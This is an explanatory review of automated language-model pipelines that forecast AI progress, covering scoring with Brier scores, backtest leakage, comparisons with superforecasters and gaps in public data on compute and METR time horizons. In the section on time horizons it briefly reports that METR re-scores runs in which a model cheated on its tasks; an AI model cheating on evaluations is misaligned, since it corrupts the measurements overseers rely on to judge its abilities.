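# Failure modes of automated language-model pipelines for forecasting AI progress

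## What does an automated AI-forecasting pipeline do, and how is it scored?

A forecasting pipeline is a chain of automated steps that writes questions about future events, searches for evidence, assigns probabilities and records outcomes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carry out most of these steps. They usually run as agents, so a model can call a search engine and use the results to choose its next query. Some people now use these pipelines to track artificial intelligence, with questions such as "Will a system reach this score by that date?" or "Will this company release a model before the summer?" One pipeline can keep forecasts for hundreds of such questions up to date.

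*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) distinguishes judgmental forecasting from statistical forecasting. A statistical forecaster fits a model to tables of numbers, such as past house prices, while a judgmental forecaster reads news and reports and weighs them against experience. For example, a judgmental forecaster might lower their estimate of a house's price after learning that the building next door has begun to tilt. Language models made it possible to automate judgmental forecasting.

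Most pipelines in the literature are general-purpose, so evidence on how well automated forecasters work comes largely from questions that have little to do with AI. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, 173 automated forecasters, or bots, faced 297 scored questions on topics from elections to space, including whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The *AI 2027 tracker* covers only AI. It follows 53 predictions from a 2025 scenario, using weekly agent runs to gather evidence and draft updates, and its maintainer approves every change of status by hand.

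### From question to score

The steps below all use one invented example. Kestrel is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) with 500 programming problems and a public leaderboard. On 15 September 2026, the best score is 71%, and a pipeline starts forecasting whether any AI system will score 80% or more on Kestrel by 30 November 2026.

Many pipelines copy their questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, or from platforms like Metaculus. Others have a model write them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turned news articles and company forecasts into 1,499 questions. Every question needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding between Yes and No. Kestrel's criteria would have to name the leaderboard that counts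 and the number of attempts a system gets at each problem. If they omit the number of attempts, a system that scores 76% on the first try and 83% on the best of five would support both a Yes and a No.

The model then searches for information. In simple designs, it writes a few queries at the start and sees only what they return. Alur and colleagues let each agent keep searching and base later queries on earlier results. An agent on the Kestrel question might start with the leaderboard, find that two laboratories plan releases in October, and then look up how much their previous models gained. It might also retrieve an old copy of the leaderboard, or news of a different benchmark with a similar name.

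The model then reads the pages and summarizes them. In *Hindcast* (2026), a system for replaying prediction markets, a research stage writes an evidence report and a separate forecasting stage turns the report into a probability. A careless summary can report a laboratory's hope of reaching 80% as something it has already achieved, and the error then carries into every later step. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, bot makers repeatedly mention a similar error, in which bots mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts.

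To get a probability, Metaculus gives its own bots a prompt with the question, background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and today's date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and for Yes. On Kestrel, the outcome if nothing changed would be No, because 71% falls short. Models tend to hedge when they give the probability, and Alur and colleagues describe forecasts of around 0.6 for events whose true probability is nearer 0.85.

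One run is not enough, because a second run of the same model may find different pages and give a different forecast. Suppose five runs on Kestrel give 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.60. Alur and colleagues found the plain mean hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and settle on a final one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the mean. A supervisor agent helped by finding why the forecasts differed and searching again to resolve those points. On Kestrel, it might discover that the 0.90 forecast was based on a rumour. Alur and colleagues then push the result away from 0.5, to undo the hedging, with a correction called Platt scaling. In its simplest form, this multiplies the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of 2, 0.60 becomes 0.69 and 0.90 becomes 0.99. None of these steps corrects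 an error that all five runs share, such as one caused by a false story that turned up in every search.

On 30 November, or earlier if a system passes 80%, a person or another agent has to resolve the question, which means deciding that the outcome is known and what it is. Metaculus (2026) runs a fortnightly contest, MiniBench, in which software both writes and resolves the roughly 60 questions, and it therefore expects somewhat noisier results. An agent that resolves the Kestrel question from a headline, without checking the leaderboard, may record a Yes for a score of 79.6% that a journalist rounded up.

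Finally, the pipeline compares each probability with the outcome and averages the results over many questions. Comparing this average with one from a different set of questions can be misleading.

### The Brier score

The standard measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Two forecasts on the Kestrel question would score as follows.

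| Forecast | A system reaches 80% | No system reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The bolder forecast gains 0.15 if the event happens and loses 0.45 if it does not, so it improves the expected score only when the true probability is above 0.75. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

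The squaring has a purpose. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast of p has the expected score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best to state the probability they believe. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If that distance were the score, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would do best to say 1. Because few people can interpret squared units, they propose an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, which turns a Brier score of 0.09 into 70%. A forecaster would get that score by giving 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that does not.

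The second term, q(1 − q), makes an average Brier score depend on how hard the questions are, even when every forecast matches the true probability. The term is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. If a forecaster gives 0.5 on ten questions like Kestrel's, all of them real toss-ups, the average score is 0.25. Adding ninety questions about very unlikely leaps in AI, each with a 1% chance of happening and a forecast of 1%, lowers the expected average to 0.034, although the forecaster's skill hasn't changed.

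Mixed sets also distort comparisons between forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events with a 5% chance each. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but gives 50% on every toss-up has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another who gives every rare event 5% but lowers the average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better. This is a problem for forecasting AI progress because an unlikely breakthrough may be the event that users most want to know about.

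Alur and colleagues scored their system and OpenAI's o3 on two sets of general questions, one harder than the other. Lower scores are better, and their system beat o3 on both sets, with 0.108 against 0.122 on the easier one and 0.126 against 0.132 on the harder one. But a reader who saw only the system's score on the harder set and o3's score on the easier one would wrongly conclude that o3 was better.

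The cleanest remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions. When that is impossible, an evaluator can try to correct for difficulty, as the Forecasting Research Institute does on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language models. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimate the difficulty of a market question from the market's Brier score. For questions drawn from statistical series, they use a regression that separates the effect of the question from that of the forecaster. These corrections reduce the penalty for a bad miss on a hard question and the credit for a good score on an easy one.

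### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the pipeline makes its forecasts before the outcomes exist. It gives its probability for Kestrel on 15 September and is scored eleven weeks later, at the end of November. Paleka and colleagues call this procedure the gold standard because no information about the outcome can have leaked into the forecast.

Waiting for questions to resolve makes scoring slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new model to its leaderboard, because its operators found that a reliable estimate needs about that much data. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the start of October 2025 and resolved them in the second half of January 2026. A developer who wants to know whether a new search tool helps cannot wait that long to test each variant, and the model may have a successor before the results arrive.

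Developers also need many questions, because, as Bosse and colleagues note, it takes a large number of outcomes to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. The formula above can be used to estimate how many. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasting 0.6 instead worsens the expected score by 0.01 per question. But the scores differ by much more on any single question, where the 0.6 forecast does worse by 0.07 if the event happens and better by 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

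A backtest avoids both problems. It tests the forecaster on past events, letting it use only what was known at an earlier date, called the as-of date. The developer can run the Kestrel question on 5 December 2026, tell the pipeline that today is 15 September, and score the answer within minutes. Past questions are also plentiful. Alur and colleagues took 322 prediction markets that had resolved in April and May 2025 and asked about each at five different dates, which gave them 1,610 questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, their live test ran for eleven days in August 2025 and covered 64 markets, too few to distinguish their system's accuracy from that of the market price.

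A backtest is as informative as a live test only if the model learned nothing in training about events after the as-of date. If it did, the backtest suffers from memory leakage. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* compares language models with human traders, whom nobody backtests because a trader cannot forget the past and say what he would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote. Statistical models avoid this problem because they contain only the data they are given.

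To avoid search leakage, the search must also return nothing from after the as-of date. In *Hindcast*, the research agent may search only a local collection of Reddit posts and is told to respect the cutoff date in every search. FutureSearch stores 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question when the question is asked, and later lets its agents search only those pages.

The choice of questions can also spoil a backtest, through what is called logical leakage. Suppose a developer in December 2026 keeps only questions that have already resolved, including one on whether a system will reach 80% on Kestrel by 2030. That question could not have resolved No before 2030, so the answer must be Yes, and a model with access to the test date can infer this without any evidence about AI.

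### The as-of date, the training cutoff and the resolution date

The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data contains nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for the model of that name and 1 September 2026 for its release. With that model in the pipeline, a backtest of the Kestrel question has this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
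| June 2026 | Training cutoff of the model |
| 1 September 2026 | Release of the model |
| 15 September 2026 | As-of date: the forecaster may use nothing later |
| 30 November 2026 | Resolution date, if no system reaches 80% sooner |
| 5 December 2026 | The developer runs the backtest |

The order of the dates matters more than the exact days. If the as-of date came before the training cutoff, say in March 2026, the model could have read in training about the events it is supposed to predict. If the resolution date came after the day of the test, there would be no outcome to score. In a live test, the as-of date is the day the forecast is made, so the training cutoff always comes before it.

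The cutoff is also less exact than it looks in the table. For an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. But its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A developer who relied on the February date and set the as-of date in April would be testing the model on months it has partly seen. Paleka and colleagues regard stated cutoffs as a guideline and recommend leaving a margin of a few months or using the release date as the safe limit. In the timeline above, the as-of date falls after the release.

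Such caution leaves only a short period for backtesting. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for the present Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so a backtest run in December can cover a little over five months of events, or less with a margin. FutureSearch reaches the same conclusion for its own work, saying that a few months are feasible but that events from a year ago or more would require an older and weaker model. No current model can be used to backtest a three-year forecast of AI progress, because a model with a suitable cutoff would have to be more than three years old.

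## How accurate are language models at forecasting AI progress?

The best automated forecasters now do about as well as the best human ones on general questions that resolve within weeks or months. There is less evidence on how well they forecast AI progress, and the results are more mixed. This evidence comes mainly from tests in which models compare existing AI systems, predict the results of small experiments, or guess when a scientific advance will appear.

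### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the performance of several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions and searches for recent material on each. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

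The institute tested each system against the assumption that it and the superforecasters are equally accurate. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear in about 41% of such comparisons even if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these tests found a clear gap in accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

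ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no system had done before. The market result matters more for forecasting AI progress, because forecasters have no long data series for events such as a model release or a surprising result.

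The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison between language models and superforecasters. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest systems answered different questions, and the comparison has to correct for differences in difficulty. This correction becomes less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

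Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this point and others. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. In 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising, and in earlier randomized trials teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Finally, a system can do well on market questions by staying close to the prices it sees. According to *The copier line*, none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown.

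Luck is another possible explanation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, quotes a superforecaster who warned that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. That would explain one system at the top better than several from separate developers. But the systems answer many of the same questions, so one favourable run of outcomes could raise all their scores.

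Good Judgment's preferred evidence is a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI forecaster did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it at a little over 90%, and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. But one correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill, because a reckless forecaster who also said 100% would have scored just as well.

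These objections limit the July finding but don't overturn it. The best AI systems seem to be about as accurate as individual superforecasters were in 2024 working largely alone.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of these problems because its professionals and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In its January to April 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 99 of the 297 scored questions to ten professional forecasters with excellent records on its platform. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. The bot team was the ten bots that scored best on the remaining questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen.

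On a yes/no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus then computed a head-to-head score,

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. If they gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 79%, the score is −1.26, which is almost exactly the average for the spring. A year earlier the average was −20.03, equivalent to 65% from the bots against 80% from the professionals.

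| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer margin of 0.26. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row. The summer margin is smaller than the spring one but less precisely estimated, so it does not show that the bots gained further ground. Wilson's test of the change between the two seasons gives a p-value of 0.784.

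A gap this small is hard to measure. If scores varied between questions as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 840 shared questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to reach twice its standard error. The spring data still make a large gap unlikely. Even at the bottom of the interval, the bots would have given 76% to outcomes that the professionals gave 80%.

These results are for teams, but someone who runs one pipeline has only one bot. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and the top bot scored −4.51 against the professional team. In the summer, four of the ten professionals did. Simple designs did worse. Metaculus runs its own bots with one standard prompt and different models, and the best of them finished 18th of 173 in the spring. Averaging all the available bots did not help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in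 the summer.

In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* called earlier claims of parity inconclusive because they came from backtests, which are open to leakage. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments provide stronger evidence because they are live tests.

### What the general results leave open

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he identifies the open problem as how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions.

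That result might not carry over to AI progress. Artificial intelligence was only one of 17 subject categories in the spring tournament, and Metaculus broke down the comparison with professionals by question format, not by subject. Some of the questions that mentioned AI companies had little to do with capabilities, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026.

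"Forecasting AI progress" also covers at least three different skills. On the invented benchmark Kestrel, where the record stands at 71%, they would look like this:

- Ranking existing systems: which of two released models scores higher on Kestrel?
- Predicting the next result: what will a model due in October score, or how much will a given change in training help?
- Dating a distant milestone: in which year will a system first solve all 500 problems?

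A forecaster who has read every leaderboard can rank the released models without knowing how soon the next ones will arrive. Researchers have tested ranking in some detail, but they have tested predicting the next result mostly on a small scale, and their results on predicting timing cover only short periods.

### Ranking existing systems

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) worked on a competition in which entrants predict whether an AI system will answer each question of an unfamiliar benchmark correctly. They gave a language model the system's name, developer, release date and settings, along with up to eight sample questions from the benchmark, and asked what share of the questions the system would get right. The prompt also included eight worked examples, each giving a system's measured score on a public benchmark.

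They then checked whether the estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each ranked 77–80% of 4,181 pairs correctly, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system and 50% for guessing. When every benchmark counts equally, the models' lead shrinks somewhat, with 71–75% correct compared with 63% for picking the newer system.

Almost all of this knowledge came from the system's name. In a separate comparison, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when given only the name and the sample questions, and 82.0% with the full description. A regression on clues in the name such as "mini" or "pro", together with the developer and release date, ordered 74.4% correctly, so such clues don't fully explain Claude's accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Claude's training data included text about these systems, and perhaps their scores on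 the same benchmarks.

The advantage shrinks on systems newer than the model's training data, which a forecasting pipeline has to deal with. Shan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an older model with a training cutoff of June 2024. It beat the release-date rule by 21 percentage points on systems from before its cutoff but did 4 points worse than the rule on later ones.

Claude Opus 5.5 did better. On pairs of systems drawn from 44 released after its cutoff, its accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than that of ordering by release date, with a 90% interval of 5 to 12. But the whole gain came from pairs that compared a system from Anthropic or OpenAI with one from another developer. Claude was no better than release date at ordering Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems among themselves, or other developers' systems among themselves. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, its lead was 2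 points, with an interval of −1 to 6.

The regression also ordered newer systems less accurately, and its accuracy fell about as much as Claude's, so memory cannot fully explain Claude's drop. The best predictor for the newer systems was their published scores on other benchmarks, which ordered 83% of the pairs correctly. A pipeline for forecasting a recent model's performance on Kestrel should therefore look up the model's other scores before relying on a language model's memory.

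Even a good ranking may not show whether a score passes a threshold. On 400 cases from benchmarks that Shan and colleagues had not used in development, the typical error of the estimated score was 13 percentage points, compared with 25 points for a constant guess of 50%. That is about as accurate as estimating the score by grading eight of the system's answers. But Kestrel's record is 9 points short of 80%, so an error of 13 points could easily put a system on the wrong side of that threshold.

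The competition also provided a small blind test on 39 cases from hidden benchmarks. Predictions that started from the language model's estimate and were made before any answers were known had a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%. This result is useful to people who evaluate existing systems, but it does not measure how well the model can forecast the performance of systems that nobody has built yet.

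### Predicting the next result

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested foresight more directly. They started with a middling solution to each of eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Three language models proposed changes to these solutions, wrote the code and trained the resulting models. One change added a second model and averaged its predictions with those of the first, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361.

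Of the 288 ideas this produced, 269 yielded usable results. Five language models then predicted the new score for each idea from the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the code change. Bansal and colleagues had asked for both ideas that would worsen the score and ideas that would improve it, so a model could not succeed by always predicting a gain.

| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Direction right |
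|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

The models were better at predicting whether a change would help than at predicting how much it would help. Their accuracy also varied so much between tasks that an average over the eight tasks is a poor guide to their accuracy on a new one. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

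Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When they fitted a line to the predictions as a function of the real changes, Claude's line had a slope of 0.61, so a real improvement of 2 standard deviations corresponded to a prediction of about 1.2. A slope below 1 does not necessarily mean that the model is too cautious, because the largest improvements are partly due to factors that no forecaster could foresee, and a sensible prediction leaves those out. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between predictions and outcomes equals the variance of the predictions, so the slope equals R². Claude's R² was 0.49, so its slope was higher than that of a calibrated forecaster with the same R².

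Someone who has only the prediction needs the reverse fit, which estimates real changes from predicted ones. Its slope is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so when Claude predicted a gain, the real gain was on average about a fifth smaller. Enlarging the predictions to correct for underestimation would make them worse.

These experiments differ greatly from the development of a leading AI model. The tasks are small and public, and the predictor receives the exact code change. A pipeline that forecasts a laboratory's next release usually has neither the code nor the starting score. Bansal and colleagues report that in earlier work on research ideas more broadly, models fine-tuned on past outcomes made the best predictions.

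Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, compared how well language models forecast results in AI and in other sciences. Their test, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. AI accounts for 1,141 of the results, mostly popular papers and new leaderboard records. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o. All six are older than the models that Bansal and colleagues tested.

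In one task, models read a description of a problem and chose which of four approaches would solve it. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time across all sciences, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. AI was one of the harder fields, with the six models averaging 53.4%, compared with 65.4% in environmental science and 48.1% in chemistry.

The models did much worse when asked whether a result would appear at all. Their average accuracy was close to 50% in every field, from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine. They were also overconfident, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy.

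This poor result may not carry over to other pipelines that answer yes/no questions, because the task was unusual. Wu and colleagues made the questions from the abstracts of papers and paired many of them with an altered version that counted as false. In one medical pair, GPT-5.4 rejected the true claim that certain compounds would strengthen the pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening side effects. It then accepted the altered claim that they would not strengthen it. Getting both right requires guessing the detailed finding of one particular paper, unlike forecasting whether any system will pass 80% on Kestrel.

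Another sign that the yes/no task measures something other than foresight is that GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on results from after its training cutoff and only about 50.3% on earlier results, which it could have read about. If a model cannot tell true claims from altered ones even for past results, its failure on future ones is weak evidence about its ability to forecast. Always answering No would get 50% on the balanced score that Wu and colleagues use for the models. The 57% they report for that strategy is the share of altered claims among the questions, so it is not comparable with the models' scores.

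They also compared GPT-4o with people, but only on AI. Both received the same packets of evidence on 100 events. People answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and picked the right approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%.

The study favours the human participants in two ways. It compares them with GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two strongest models in CUSP at picking the approach, did much better on that task. The participants also answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognized, but they still knew how quickly AI had advanced in the meantime. The comparison is good evidence that the evidence packets allowed better answers than GPT-4o gave, but it cannot show that people would beat a current pipeline.

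### Dating a milestone

CUSP also asked models to predict the month in which each result would become public. The score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer gets 1. On this task, the models did best on AI, averaging 0.481, compared with 0.272 on biology and 0.198 on chemistry. A single forecast would get these scores if it missed by about 7, 13 and 16 months, respectively.

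The ranking of fields may partly reflect how the test works. Every result in CUSP appeared before April 2026, so a model that predicts earlier dates for AI than for chemistry will score higher on AI, even if it has no information about the particular advance.

The most consistent finding was that the models predicted dates that were too late. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as a bias that could lead people to invest too late in fast-moving fields.

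However, some of the lateness comes from the choice of questions. If a large number of advances were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next two years, a well-informed forecaster would predict the midpoint, 12 months away, for each. A test after seven months could include only the advances that had already arrived, which would have taken three and a half months on average. The forecaster's predictions would look more than eight months too late on average, even though the forecaster had made no mistake. GPT-5.4 was in a similar position because the last results in CUSP came only about seven months after its training cutoff in August 2025.

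A fairer test uses questions set before anyone knows the answer, and CUSP includes some of these. One was when a system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, where the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. All the models gave dates later than the true one, May 2026. The question closely resembles the Kestrel question, and the result suggests that models really do predict progress too late, but it is a single case.

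When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search for material from before its cutoff, its date score on later events rose by only 0.07. Unrestricted search, which could find the announcement itself, added another 0.44. On the 100 AI events, people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to errors of about four and six months respectively, but people had the advantage of hindsight, as they did on the other tasks.

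None of this evidence tests a current model on a milestone several years away, because current models' training cutoffs are too recent. GPT-4o has the longest forecasting horizon in CUSP, at 29 months, but its results are better evidence about a model from 2024 than about today's pipelines.

In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a straight line through the institute's results up to October 2025 pointed to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026. The straight line has been the closest so far, but the survey forecasts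 may still prove right because they were about beating the superforecasters, which is harder than matching them.

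## Why is the public record of AI progress hard to forecast from?

Forecasters often start by extending a line through past scores to predict when AI will reach a milestone, as in the projection of parity on ForecastBench in November 2026. This is reliable only if all the scores measure the same thing in the same way. Public records of AI progress often don't meet this condition, because evaluators keep changing their tests and developers withhold much of the data.

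### What a score depends on

Suppose a pipeline keeps a table of Kestrel results with columns for the model, score and date. One row shows 71% in September and the next shows 78% in October. The second model may be better, but the row would look the same if its developer had allowed it five attempts at each problem instead of one, given it ten times the computing budget, or run it on a new edition of Kestrel without the faulty problems.

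Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score as, in slightly simplified notation,

Y = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + ε,

where θ is the model's ability on the date of the test, b the benchmark, v its version, p the prompting or agent set-up, r the computing budget, j the grader and ε random error. Costa does not fit this equation but uses it to list what a forecaster must hold constant or correct for. The pipeline's table omits v, p, r and j, so nobody who reads it later can tell a change in one of them from a change in the model.

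The same problem affects the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it has a 50% chance of success according to METR's fitted curve. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose an agent set-up for each model after trying it on a few practice tasks. They also check whether the model had a large enough budget and re-score runs in which it cheated.

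Different analyses of the same runs can give different results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. A question on whether any model had reached ten hours could have resolved either way, depending on whether the public tasks were included.

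*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, a factor of 2.7 apart. Assuming a bell curve on a log scale, the same percentiles for Opus 4.6 are a factor of about 3 apart. The uncertainty about a model that people were already using was therefore as large as Cotra's uncertainty about the longest horizon many months ahead.

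The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would move the date they pass a fixed threshold by almost five months. A pipeline can therefore forecast the rate of growth more safely than the date horizons reach 24 hours.

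AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even when ability improves unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while the best models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range could overstate how fast they would improve afterwards.

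### Missing data on compute and time horizons

Many forecasts relate performance to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If the relationship is stable, a forecaster can predict performance by estimating how much compute developers will use in future. Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records of performance and compute, and found that the records could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions.

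Costa's audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 selected systems. Of these, 35 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 27 are closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers.

| Data available | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon, so there are only seven data points for comparing the two directly. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of compute, because algorithms, training data and evaluation methods may have changed along with it.

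The gaps are systematic. Whether a developer publishes compute figures depends on its commercial position, whether it releases the model, and the year. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. To test an open-weight model, it must also find a hosting company that will not retain its private tasks.

Developers also have a reason to withhold the most useful evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. Evidence about what speeds up AI progress may therefore be especially likely to stay out of the public record.

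These gaps can bias a forecast, whereas random gaps would mainly make it less precise. If a pipeline drops every incomplete record, it fits its trend to seven systems, none from 2026, and then applies that trend to the newest models. If it instead fills each gap with the average of the known values, it will probably underestimate the compute of the newest closed models and so attribute too much of their performance to better algorithms.

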